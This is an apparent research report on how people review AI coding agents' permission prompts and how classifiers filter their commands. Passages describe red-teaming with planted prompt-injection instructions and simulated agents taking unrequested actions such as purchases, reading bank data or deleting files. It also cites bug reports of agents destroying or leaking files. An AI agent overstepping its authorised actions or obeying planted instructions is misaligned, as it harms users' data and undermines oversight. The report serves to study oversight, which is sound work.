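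Slips may also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who keep giving the same answer can get into the habit of saying "absent" too quickly. In some simple searches, people who could correct their last answer caught many of these mistakes. A developer who clicks "yes" and immediately regrets it has made this kind of error, and a chance to undo the action would help her more than a warning.

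A more recent explanation is that attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. If their title is right, the low-prevalence effect has much in common with the drifting attention that some researchers blame for the vigilance decrement, and is not simply a deliberate change of criterion.

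Rarity can make people more willing to report a target, rather than less. In some experiments, when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became less common, people began to count milder examples. One suggested reason for the difference is whether people receive feedback on their answers. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) studies the role of feedback in visual search. People who review confirmation prompts seldom find out whether they were right, so some of them might respond to a good filter by rejecting more and more harmless actions.

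### When one type of danger is extremely rare

A filter usually stops some dangers better than others. If it stops nearly every command that deletes files but few that leak passwords, deletions become extremely rare among the prompts a person sees, while other dangers remain. Research on visual search suggests that people respond to how common each type of target is, not just to how often they find any target.

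Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied this using a very large set of searches from an airport-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so the gap may be partly because the rare ones were harder to recognise or less familiar. Players also had less at stake than airport staff.

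In the earlier coding example, about 0.1% of the prompts behind a 90% filter concerned dangerous actions. If those ten actions were of several types, each type would be rarer still. A catch rate estimated from common dangers would overstate how often the reviewer catches rare ones. Airports partly address this by adding fake threat images to the X-rays.

### Email attacks at three rates

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the low-prevalence effect in a task closer to approving prompts. Participants did simulated clerical work on 300 emails that involved sensitive personal information. Depending on the condition, 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

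Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the attack rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Going from 2% to 1% would lower it about as much as going from 20% to 10%. But three attack rates are weak evidence for the shape of a curve, and each person saw only three attacks at the 1% rate, so extending the curve to one attack in 10,000 emails would be guesswork.

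Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because automation that makes attacks rarer also makes people more likely to miss those that remain. As with the missed tools, the paradox is about the share of attacks that succeed, not the number. Cutting attacks from 20% to 1% of messages reduces them twentyfold, so the number that succeed would rise only if people became more than twenty times as likely to fall for each one.

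The researchers set the attack rates themselves, so the experiment measures the effect of rarity but not the added effect of trusting a filter. In the robot experiment, trust and rarity changed together. To separate them, an experimenter could give two groups the same rare dangers and tell only one group that a filter had checked first. The result would affect the choice of remedy. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which recording participants on video improved their overall detection but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. Holding reviewers individually accountable might therefore reduce loafing but still leave them prone to missing rare dangers.

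Sawyer and Hancock also considered how someone might exploit the effect by deliberately making attacks rare, to target the person instead of the software. An attacker with only a few good attempts could benefit from a filter that stops other people's attacks, because the recipient would have almost stopped expecting one.

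## When the filter rarely or never rejects anything

If a filter rejects no commands for a month, there may have been nothing to reject, or the filter may have stopped working on the first day. The reviewer's screen looks the same either way. People easily miss rare dangers even when the filter works well, so a reviewer may take a long time to notice that it has failed.

### Four filters that look alike

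| Filter | Why it rejects nothing | What it would do with a dangerous command |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with nothing to stop | Every command so far was safe | Stop it |
| Lax | It demands more evidence of danger than any command has presented | Stop it only in an extreme case |
| Broken | It has crashed, or its rules no longer match the commands | Let it through |
| Sham | It never examines anything | Let it through |

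Only the last column matters for safety, and nobody can fill it in from a record of zero rejections. The four filters do equally well while all the commands are safe, but they differ when the agent gets a new kind of task and issues its first dangerous command.

A broken filter and a sham filter let the same commands through, but reviewers come to trust them for different reasons. They may trust a filter that broke last week because it had worked well for a year, while they trust a sham only because of its label or what someone said about it.

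### What an uneventful run can establish

*Missing data as data* gives the example of a city in which no one reports a burglary. If 99% of residents have answered, burglaries are at least rare. If only 10% have answered, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence. A filter that hides its rejections is like a city where nobody answers, because the reviewer would see no rejections whether the filter blocked a hundred commands or none.

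The reviewer has one other kind of evidence, which is how many of the prompts turned out to be dangerous. Suppose that 300 prompts in a row were harmless. If a share π of all prompts were dangerous, the chance of such a run would be (1 − π)³⁰⁰. The largest π that still gives the run a 5% chance is

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect. For n cases without an event, the result is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 harmless prompts, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of prompts are dangerous. In the earlier example, an idle filter leaves 1% of prompts dangerous, while a filter that catches 90% of dangers leaves 0.1%. Lowering the limit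 to 0.1% would take 3,000 harmless prompts.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, but 300 commands from one afternoon's work on one project are not. It also assumes that somebody would have noticed a danger. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who read that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If the person approving commands recognises only 44% of the dangerous ones, 300 prompts without a recognised danger put the upper limit on the proportion of dangerous commands at about 2.3%. If she approves the prompts without reading them, they provide no evidence about how common dangerous commands are.

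A low limit also doesn't show that the filter works, since the agent may produce few dangerous commands. To bound the filter's miss rate, we need n to be the number of dangerous commands it received. A filter that stopped 30 out of 30 probably misses no more than about 10%. But if only 1% of commands are dangerous, it takes about 3,000 commands to collect those 30, and someone has to identify them. If the filter has never received a dangerous command, n is zero and its miss rate could be anything.

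Even a reviewer who reasons correctly can come to trust an idle filter more. A reviewer who recognises 44% of dangerous commands has about a 27% chance of recognising none in 300 prompts behind the idle filter, and about an 87% chance behind the working filter. Such a run is therefore about three times as likely with the working filter, so a reviewer who began by giving the filter even odds of working should end up about 77% sure that it does. More than a quarter of the reviewers behind the idle filter would have such a run and wrongly conclude that the filter probably works. If they then read less carefully, they are even more likely to recognise no dangerous commands in the next 300 prompts.

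### Described and experienced reliability

Reviewers usually hear about a filter before they work with it. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016) point out that most experiments let people learn how reliable automation is by using it, although real users may well get a description instead. Decision researchers have found that people choose differently when they read the odds than when they learn them from experience, a difference they call the description-experience gap.

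Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) reported two experiments in which people used an automated detector to help them identify phishing emails (fraudulent messages that imitate trustworthy ones). The researchers varied the detector's reliability, whether participants read a description of it, and whether they got feedback. Feedback brought participants' trust closer to the level the detector's reliability warranted, both in their behaviour and in their own ratings. Reading a description raised only the trust they reported.

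This complicates the earlier calculation, in which a reviewer who knew that the filter missed half the dangers did much better than one who believed it caught 90%. The calculation assumed that people act on the figure they believe. If the phishing result carries over, publishing a filter's true catch rate may change what reviewers say about the filter without changing how they check. An exaggerated figure would then also do less damage than the calculation suggests. But a reviewer behind a blocking filter lacks the remedy that worked in the experiments, because she rarely learns what the approved commands did.

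### Sham AI

Research on placebos comes closer to a filter that does nothing. A placebo is a treatment without an active ingredient, such as a sugar pill, and any benefit comes from the patient's expectations. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a description of non-existent software could have a similar effect.

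The participants solved word puzzles online. In the first experiment, one group was told that nothing would adjust the difficulty. A second was told that wrong answers would lead to easier puzzles and right answers to harder ones. A third was told that an AI would read their stress from a webcam and use it to choose puzzles. In fact, all three groups got the same 20 puzzles in random order. The two groups that had been promised adaptation still gave higher ratings than the first for how well the puzzles had adapted (averages of 4.3 and 4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 3.5).

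The second group could have caught the deception by checking whether an easier puzzle followed each mistake. Kosch and colleagues conclude from the ratings that people did not check. They suggest confirmation bias as a reason, since an easy puzzle will sometimes follow a mistake by chance, and people may remember those times better than the others. A reviewer who takes each harmless prompt as a sign that the filter is working would make the same error.

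In the second experiment, 75 people did puzzles both with the sham webcam AI and without it. They expected to solve about three more out of 40 with the AI, but they solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it. Using the sham lowered their opinion of their performance equally in both conditions, so they still thought they had done better with the AI.

People can also expect a sham system to help them after reading that it makes performance worse. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), participants identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. An AI supposedly adapted the pace to their stress, as measured by electrodes on their fingers. Half the participants read that the system had improved performance. The others read that it had made performance worse and was "unreliable" and "risky". Both groups expected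 to do better with the system than without it.

For half the session, everyone saw an on-screen notice that the AI was active, and for the other half they saw a notice that it was inactive, so this is a reasonable test of what such a notice can do. With the "active" notice, people answered slightly faster (604 milliseconds instead of 611) and were right slightly more often (90.1% instead of 89.4%). Kloft and colleagues fitted a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary and then answers. In the model, people gathered evidence faster when told the sham AI was active, and they also required slightly more of it before answering. The differences are tiny, but they don't fit the assumption that people try less hard as soon as they think software is helping.

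In an online follow-up with 90 people, everyone read the negative description of the AI, but half had to answer questions about it correctly before going on. That half no longer expected to give more correct answers with the AI, though they still expected to be faster. A warning that a filter misses a great deal may therefore have some effect if reviewers have to show they understand it, but very little if they can click past it.

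A third study, *The placebo effect of human augmentation* (Villa, Kosch and colleagues, 2023), found a less welcome change in behaviour. Participants wore a cap of electrodes that supposedly played inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking. They turned over cards for points and could stop at any time before they hit a card that lost them many points. Each round began with the cards face up for a second, followed by a shuffle too fast to follow, which made it seem that the sham could help. People whose expectations rose took more risks with the sham. The researchers had rigged 13 of the 20 rounds so that the losing cards came last, so taking more risks usually earned more points. Likewise, when dangers are rare, approving prompts unread usually turns out well. The analysis included only 27 people, so the result needs repeating.

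Participants in these studies were told that an AI chose the puzzles or set the pace, but they still had to give every answer themselves, so they had no reason to try less. A sham filter is different because reviewers are told it has already done their job. The placebo studies are good evidence that people will believe in software that does nothing and keep believing after using it, but they can't show whether people would check less because of it.

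### The first failure

People can become less careful when automation makes no visible errors, even if nobody has praised it, as the flight simulation with a single failure suggests. But people in that simulation had watched the automation correct gauges, and those working behind the circuit-board robot had seen it mark real defects. A sham filter does no useful work for a reviewer to observe. It also never starts failing, because it lets every danger through from the first prompt on. The reviewer will see the first danger she recognises as the filter's first failure. If that happens early, she may never come to trust the filter, but if she misses the first few dangers, she approaches later ones with more confidence even though she is no better protected.

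### Hidden and visible rejections

If reviewers could see what the filter rejects, they could tell a filter that blocks silently from one that never blocks. In the earlier example, the working filter rejected 189 of 10,000 commands, about half of them by mistake. Such a filter has only a 0.3% chance of passing 300 commands in a row, so a team that saw its rejections could spot a breakdown within days. Spotting one takes much longer when dangers are rare and the filter makes almost no false alarms. If the filter should reject one command in 10,000, it would have to pass about 30,000 in a row before the team had good reason to suspect a fault.

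Visible rejections have other advantages. If the reviewer can read the blocked commands, and not just a count, she gets practice recognising dangerous ones and can see which rejections were mistakes. She also learns that dangerous commands do turn up, which might make her more careful.

But rejections might also make the reviewer less careful, since every justified one is a success for the filter. A list of blocked commands includes hits and false alarms but not misses, whereas feedback in a phishing task can show that the detector passed a fraudulent email. A filter that catches half the dangers and one that catches nearly all of them could both produce an impressive list. A reviewer who judges the filter by that list is relying on real but one-sided experience, which could leave her more confident than a filter that rejected nothing would have.

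Another weakness of showing only the number of rejections is that a fake filter could do the same. Showing how many commands the filter examined as well as how many it rejected is more informative, because people who see "0 of 5,000" can at least consider whether zero is plausible.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have put a filter that never rejects anything in front of confirmation prompts. Sham controls are uncommon in software research in general. Kosch and colleagues searched a large computing library for work on placebos and found 27 relevant publications, only four of which compared a working system with a sham.

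The experiment would need to assign people at random to four groups. Suppose an agent issues 200 commands, ten of them dangerous, and a working filter stops eight of the ten. The remaining two are the test commands, which reach every participant at the same two points in the session.

| Group | What participants hear | Dangerous prompts among 200 | Rejections they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Nothing has checked the commands | 10 | None |
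| Sham filter | A filter has checked them | 10 | None |
| Working filter, hidden rejections | A filter has checked them | 2 | None |
| Working filter, visible rejections | A filter has checked them | 2 | 8, with the text of each command |

In the last two groups, harmless commands replace the eight that the filter stops, so everyone answers the same number of prompts. The researchers then compare the groups only on how often they reject the two test commands.

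The first two groups answer identical prompts, so a difference between them would come from believing that a filter is present. The sham group and the group with hidden rejections share that belief but see different numbers of dangers, so comparing them isolates the effect of rarity. The last two groups also answer identical prompts and differ only in what they see of the filter's work.

One test command should come early, before any other danger, and the other near the end. At the early one, the sham group can judge the filter only by its description. By the late one, participants in that group who recognised some of the other dangers have reason to doubt the filter, while the rest have seen it make no apparent mistakes.

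The experiment would not require anyone to run a dangerous command. Anthropic's test in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it did no harm. The 13.6% catch rate in that test gives a rough idea of the sample size needed. If people without a filter caught 13.6% and a sham filter halved that, about 310 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference on a single command. If the sham filter lowered the rate only to 10%, the experiment would need more than 1,200 per group. Dangerous commands that people recognise about half the time without a filter would be a better choice, because about 390 people per group would then be enough to detect a drop to 40%.

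The researchers should also record how many safe commands each group rejects, because a group could catch fewer dangerous commands either by needing more evidence before rejecting one or by reading them less well. At the end, they should ask participants how many dangers they thought the filter had stopped. When Kloft and colleagues asked about their sham, only 27 of 64 people said they had fully believed in it, and ten said they had not believed in it at all. If most of the sham group doubted the filter, they would behave much like the group without one, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that an idle filter is harmless.

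## Permission prompts for AI agents, with and without a filter

Two studies from August 2026 come close to the missing experiment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which Anthropic gave the same dangerous commands to people and to its classifier, but did not test the two in sequence. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise a simulated assistant. For some of them, a model first approved the actions that looked harmless, and they answered prompts about the rest.

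### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

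With so many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% catch rate by only about two points either way. It's less clear what the test measured, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, and without that number the catch rate can't be split into sensitivity and criterion. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, which is the share of all prompts that Claude Code's users refuse, their d′ would be roughly 0.8, compared with 2 for the reviewer in the earlier example. Since the commands were clearly dangerous, a d′ that low more likely means that many testers didn't read the prompt than that they read it and couldn't recognize the danger.

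### The misses overlap

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed six that people refused. The other cells follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier stopped (137 of 937) but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. A gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one study in a hundred if the 1,053 trials were independent. They may not have been, because many testers could have seen the same command. If two or three commands account for most of the classifier's misses, the evidence is weaker than this calculation implies.

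The most likely explanation for the overlap is that some commands look harmless to both people and classifiers. Tester fatigue can't explain it, because the classifier's block rate stayed the same as sessions went on.

Adding the testers' catches to the classifier's raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 of 1,053), so a person who behaved exactly like these testers would add about half a percentage point. Two independent checkers with the same individual catch rates would have reached 90.5%.

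But all the testers, including those who made the six refusals, worked without the classifier. The 5.2% therefore accounts for the remaining commands being harder to recognise, but not for people becoming less careful because they trust a filter, so a person and classifier working together could do worse.

It could also do better, because real users know what they meant to allow. Anthropic examined the classifier's misses on real actions and found that in most of them it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A developer who asked for a cleanup knows whether she meant to include the branches on the team's server, while a tester doing an assigned task has much less to go on. If the developer reads the prompt, she can use that knowledge to catch a miss of this kind.

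### The decline after 50 prompts

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Habituation or fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people.

The testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who stopped earlier. Suppose that 17% of testers read every prompt and the rest read none. If only a quarter of the readers reached 50 prompts, because reading takes time, and all the others did, readers would make up about 5% of those who remained. The catch rate would then fall from 17% to about 5% even though nobody had become less careful.

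The tasks could matter too, since an agent struggling with a hard problem issues more commands, and its user may have other things to worry about. To rule these explanations out, the researchers would have to choose at random, before the session, which prompt to replace for each tester, and keep everyone working until that point. Anthropic doesn't say that it did this. The decline is a reason to suspect that long runs of prompts reduce attention, but it doesn't measure how quickly one person's attention fades.

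### Whose catch rate is 13.6%?

Anthropic built the classifier, ran the comparison and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. It reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more finished code changes. Anthropic doesn't list the commands used in the comparison. If they came from the categories the classifier was designed to block, the 89% figure makes the classifier look better than it is, even though an outside vendor recorded the answers.

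The human figure also may not reflect ordinary use. The testers may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. But none of their own files were at risk, and approving everything was the quickest way to finish. As discussed earlier, people have little reason to read prompts when they bear none of the damage. A developer working on her own company's database would probably refuse more often, but the study doesn't measure how much more.

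The comparison therefore depends on who would otherwise answer the prompts. By the break-even condition, a filter that replaces a person who catches 13.6% of dangers needs to catch only 13.6%, and the classifier easily meets that threshold even if 89% is much too high an estimate. To replace a reviewer who catches 84%, it would need to catch 84%. In an earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, which makes it about as good as such a reviewer. But with only 52 cases, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

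Anthropic's engineers acknowledged that auto mode is arguably "a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What users do outside the study

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. The 93% quoted earlier comes from an older Anthropic engineering post. But people rejected 39% of plans, which are outlines of intended work that the agent can submit before it starts.

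Anthropic reads the contrast as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. They may well do so, because a plan is in plain language and decides what happens next. But refusing a plan in the product differs from refusing a command, because the user chooses to keep planning and tells Claude what to change. Many of the 39% may have been people improving a draft rather than reacting to a danger. A long plan is also far more likely than a single command to contain something the user wants done differently.

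Many users have turned off at least some of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which lets any matching command run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so between about 24% and 48% of users had a rule that allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips nearly all prompts.

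The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that still appeared after users had silenced many others. Allow-rules also affect the comparison with auto mode, which suspends the broadest of them while it is on. Without auto mode, the actions such a rule allows go unchecked, so almost any catch rate by the classifier is an improvement.

Anthropic compared harm in real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

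Users chose auto mode themselves at that time rather than being assigned to it at random, and those who chose it may have had different projects and habits from those who didn't. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If 1 in 100 manual sessions and 3 in 100 auto mode sessions were flagged, the rates of serious harm would be 6.3 and 7.2 per 10,000 sessions, slightly lower with manual approval. Those flagging rates are invented, but the published figures don't rule them out.

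Two outside firms attacked the classifier at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack the agent with instructions planted in material it would read, and no attempt succeeded in auto mode. Even with the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Yan cites an independent stress test of automated permission systems, including Claude Code's, that found they missed some overreaching actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

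### The person's new place in auto mode

When Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview, *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In current versions, it is the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan, unless a setting specifies another mode.

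With the most widely used filter of this kind, the actions the classifier allows usually run without a person reviewing them, so no one can catch its misses beforehand. A few prompts remain, because users can write rules that always require one, some connected tools require a person's consent, and the agent asks before it first reads a file outside the folders it is working in.

Prompts also return when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Unlike the prompts in the August test, each of these is an alarm, as in a clearing design, because it follows repeated blocks. The person has to decide whether the classifier is wrongly blocking the agent or the agent is out of line. The study includes no catch rate for people in that position.

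Two features of the product make an idle filter easier to notice. When the classifier blocks an action, the user gets a notification and the action goes on a list, where the user can approve it for another try, so a user can at least notice if nothing is ever blocked. When Anthropic's server does the checking, an action that gets no verdict doesn't run, so a crash there stops the work, which is annoying but hard to overlook.

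However, a visible block is weak evidence that a filter works. The payroll company Gusto found a classifier denial in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence of "real work". In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 checks of harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one denial, so Gusto's figure could consist entirely of mistakes.

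The manual prompt has also changed. For most shell commands, it now includes an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. A user tired of prompts can now switch with one click to having a classifier check commands. Previously, the easy way to avoid prompts was to add an allow-rule, which let matching commands run without any check.

### Yan's simulated day

Yan's participants had no professional background in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same day of 18 actions, such as sorting an inbox and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participant had assigned. The other seven went beyond those tasks; for example, the assistant offered to buy a $25 lounge pass, read the participant's bank transactions, or permanently delete an old timesheet.

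One group had to approve or deny every action. In the second group, a model had already approved eight necessary actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants in the third group first set rules for four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each type, they chose whether the assistant should always go ahead, always ask, or never do it. All other actions ran automatically.

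| | Every action prompts | Model clears eight | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Approvals when an unrequested action prompted | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Unrequested actions that ran | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

Comparing the first two columns isolates the effect of a filter most cleanly. Participants approved 5.8 percentage points more of the unrequested actions when a model had screened them first. Yan gives no interval for this difference, but it can be estimated from the intervals for the other comparisons. Those are about what one would expect if people varied equally in all three groups, and on that assumption the 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to +17 points. The result is therefore consistent with a filter doing anything from no harm to a good deal of harm to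 people's judgement. Determining whether a difference of 5.8 points is real would take about 300 people per group.

Even so, the estimate is somewhat useful, because approvals should have fallen. The second group had heard that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request. Seven of their ten prompts concerned unrequested actions, compared with seven of 18 in the first group, so a prompt was much stronger grounds for suspicion. There is no sign that anyone became more cautious as a result, and the estimated interval excludes a drop of more than about six points.

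Yan's study is discouraging for designers of clearing filters. The model sent every unrequested action to a person for confirmation, a catch rate of 100%, but the model and person together stopped only 54% of these actions.

The 66.8% in the third column is the most striking figure but needs the most qualification, because participants saw a prompt only for the types of action they had chosen to be asked about. Someone who strongly objected to an assistant reading private messages could have chosen "never", and the 66.8% would not include that refusal. This selection can't account for the whole gap, however. Rules settled 46 of the 245 unrequested actions without a prompt. Even if participants would have refused all 46, they would have approved 54% overall, still well above 40%.

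The other weakness is how people were assigned to groups. Yan began by assigning them at random, then recruited 19 more for the rules group alone to increase its size. Without these late recruits, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the group that approved everything by hand (95% interval 10 to 40), compared with 20 points fewer in the full sample. The late recruits therefore didn't create the difference, but the properly randomised comparison includes only 16 people in the rules group.

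It is unclear why writing rules would make people more permissive. The number of prompts doesn't explain it, since the participants who wrote rules had fewer to answer than the first group but slightly more than the second. They may have felt protected by their rules, although they rated their control no higher than the other groups did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the assistant was waiting for an answer.

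Before the simulated day began, participants said whether an assistant should ever do certain things without being asked. These answers were a poor guide to how they later responded to prompts. The rules group got prompts for 56 actions that they had said an assistant should never take unasked, and approved 24 of them.

None of this transfers directly to a developer's terminal, partly because an unrequested action isn't necessarily harmful. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and it is hard to say they were wrong. Leaving out that action lowers all three approval rates but keeps their order (32%, 40% and 61%). Unrequested actions were also extremely common, whereas behind a good filter perhaps one prompt in a thousand concerns a danger. A session of about 11 minutes is also too short to tire anyone.

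### Why agent users stop reading

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. These answers are self-reported, and people who care about permissions were probably more likely to take part. Still, a third said they had become less careful over time.

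Their reasons included more than fatigue. Only one interviewee's account sounds like habituation. This person had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all alike and "stopped caring". The others had weighed the effort of reading against what they thought they would gain from it, much as the earlier calculation would suggest. One said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another, with three hours to deliver, read nothing and tested the result afterwards. Several relied on a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach.

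Some developers also check the agent's work outside the permission prompt. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that they set limits in advance, plan jointly with the agent, watch it work and review the results. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.9% said they review the agent's changes by hand. A developer who approves a file edit unread because she will inspect every changed line in an hour is still overseeing the agent. But the habit becomes dangerous when the next prompt looks the same and approving it would send a password to a stranger.

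About three-quarters of the survey's respondents say they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% say they do so when a request is unexpected. This is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, where the planted command was both unexpected and clearly dangerous. The testers may have cared less than these practitioners would have. Or people may check more closely only when they notice that a command is unexpected, which they can't do if they aren't reading.

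In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), twelve regular users of AI tools described something similar. Some deliberately skipped checks when little was at stake. Others realised only later that they had not been paying attention, usually after an obvious failure such as a citation to a nonexistent article. The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily spotted faulty code when something visibly failed, but they often missed defects that produced no outward sign, while feeling confident that they had checked. A harmful command that has passed a filter likewise gives no outward sign that something is wrong.

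Bug reports show the consequences. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. The user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt appeared but didn't convey what the command would do. (A few reports belong to both groups.)

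Such a collection can't show how well prompts work, because a user who reads a prompt and refuses it has nothing to report. It does suggest that inattentive clicking is only part of the problem. More often, the user had removed the prompt. And attention wouldn't have saved many of the 31. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a setup script, a routine two-word command that runs whatever code the script contains. A developer could read that prompt carefully every time and be no better able to tell when to refuse it.

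## Choosing which actions to put to a person

A prompt the reviewer can't judge still takes her time and may leave her less attentive to the next one. The designer of a confirmation step therefore has to decide which actions are worth asking about.

### Setting a threshold

A system can give every action a risk score, run those below a threshold, and ask a person about the rest. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions run without review, but the person has to check more safe ones. In a clearing design, this threshold is the filter's response criterion.

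Suppose an action has a probability p of being dangerous and would then do harm L. If it runs without a prompt, the expected harm is pL. If a reviewer with catch rate h sees it first, the expected harm falls to p(1 − h)L, but the prompt has a cost a, made up of reading time and occasional false rejections. A prompt is worthwhile when

p × h × L > a

In the earlier example with the 90% filter, a prompt shown to an ideal reviewer prevents about five seconds of expected harm but takes ten seconds to read. If a miss could instead destroy a 40-hour week of work, the prompt would prevent about a minute of expected harm and be well worth reading.

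This rule treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't account for the possibility that an extra prompt makes the reviewer worse at answering all the others.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models that effect with 125 actions a coding agent might propose. Turan chose mostly hard cases, including harmless commands that look alarming and dangerous ones in disguise. Of the 125 actions, Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the others.

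Turan first assumed a perfect reviewer and set penalties of 1 for stopping a safe action, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that belonged in the blocked group. The policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything, because a 2% chance that an action belonged in the blocked group was enough to justify a prompt, and a quarter of the actions in the set belonged there.

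Turan then let the reviewer tire. After ℓ prompts, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 prompts. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each prompt until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there.

For this reviewer, the safest policy was to ask about 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones still got through. Under full escalation (sending every action to a person), 57% of the dangerous actions got through.

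In the model, the best policy sends this reviewer 80 prompts, more than three times the reviewer's capacity. This is because an exhausted reviewer still catches one in five dangerous actions, but can't catch any that run without a prompt.

Fatigue alone also isn't enough to produce the peak. If the risk scores were random and the dangers were spread evenly through the queue, each additional prompt would add at least a 20% chance of catching any danger it contained, so asking about everything would catch the most. Cutting prompts helps only if the score removes mostly safe actions, so that dangerous ones reach the reviewer sooner. A team with a poor risk score can't use this model to justify asking less.

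Turan states that the fatigue curve is assumed rather than measured in real people, and that the peak follows from this assumption. The curve also includes no recovery from fatigue. If the reviewer started fresh each day, the same 125 actions spread over five days would stay within the capacity of 25, and the reviewer would catch every danger.

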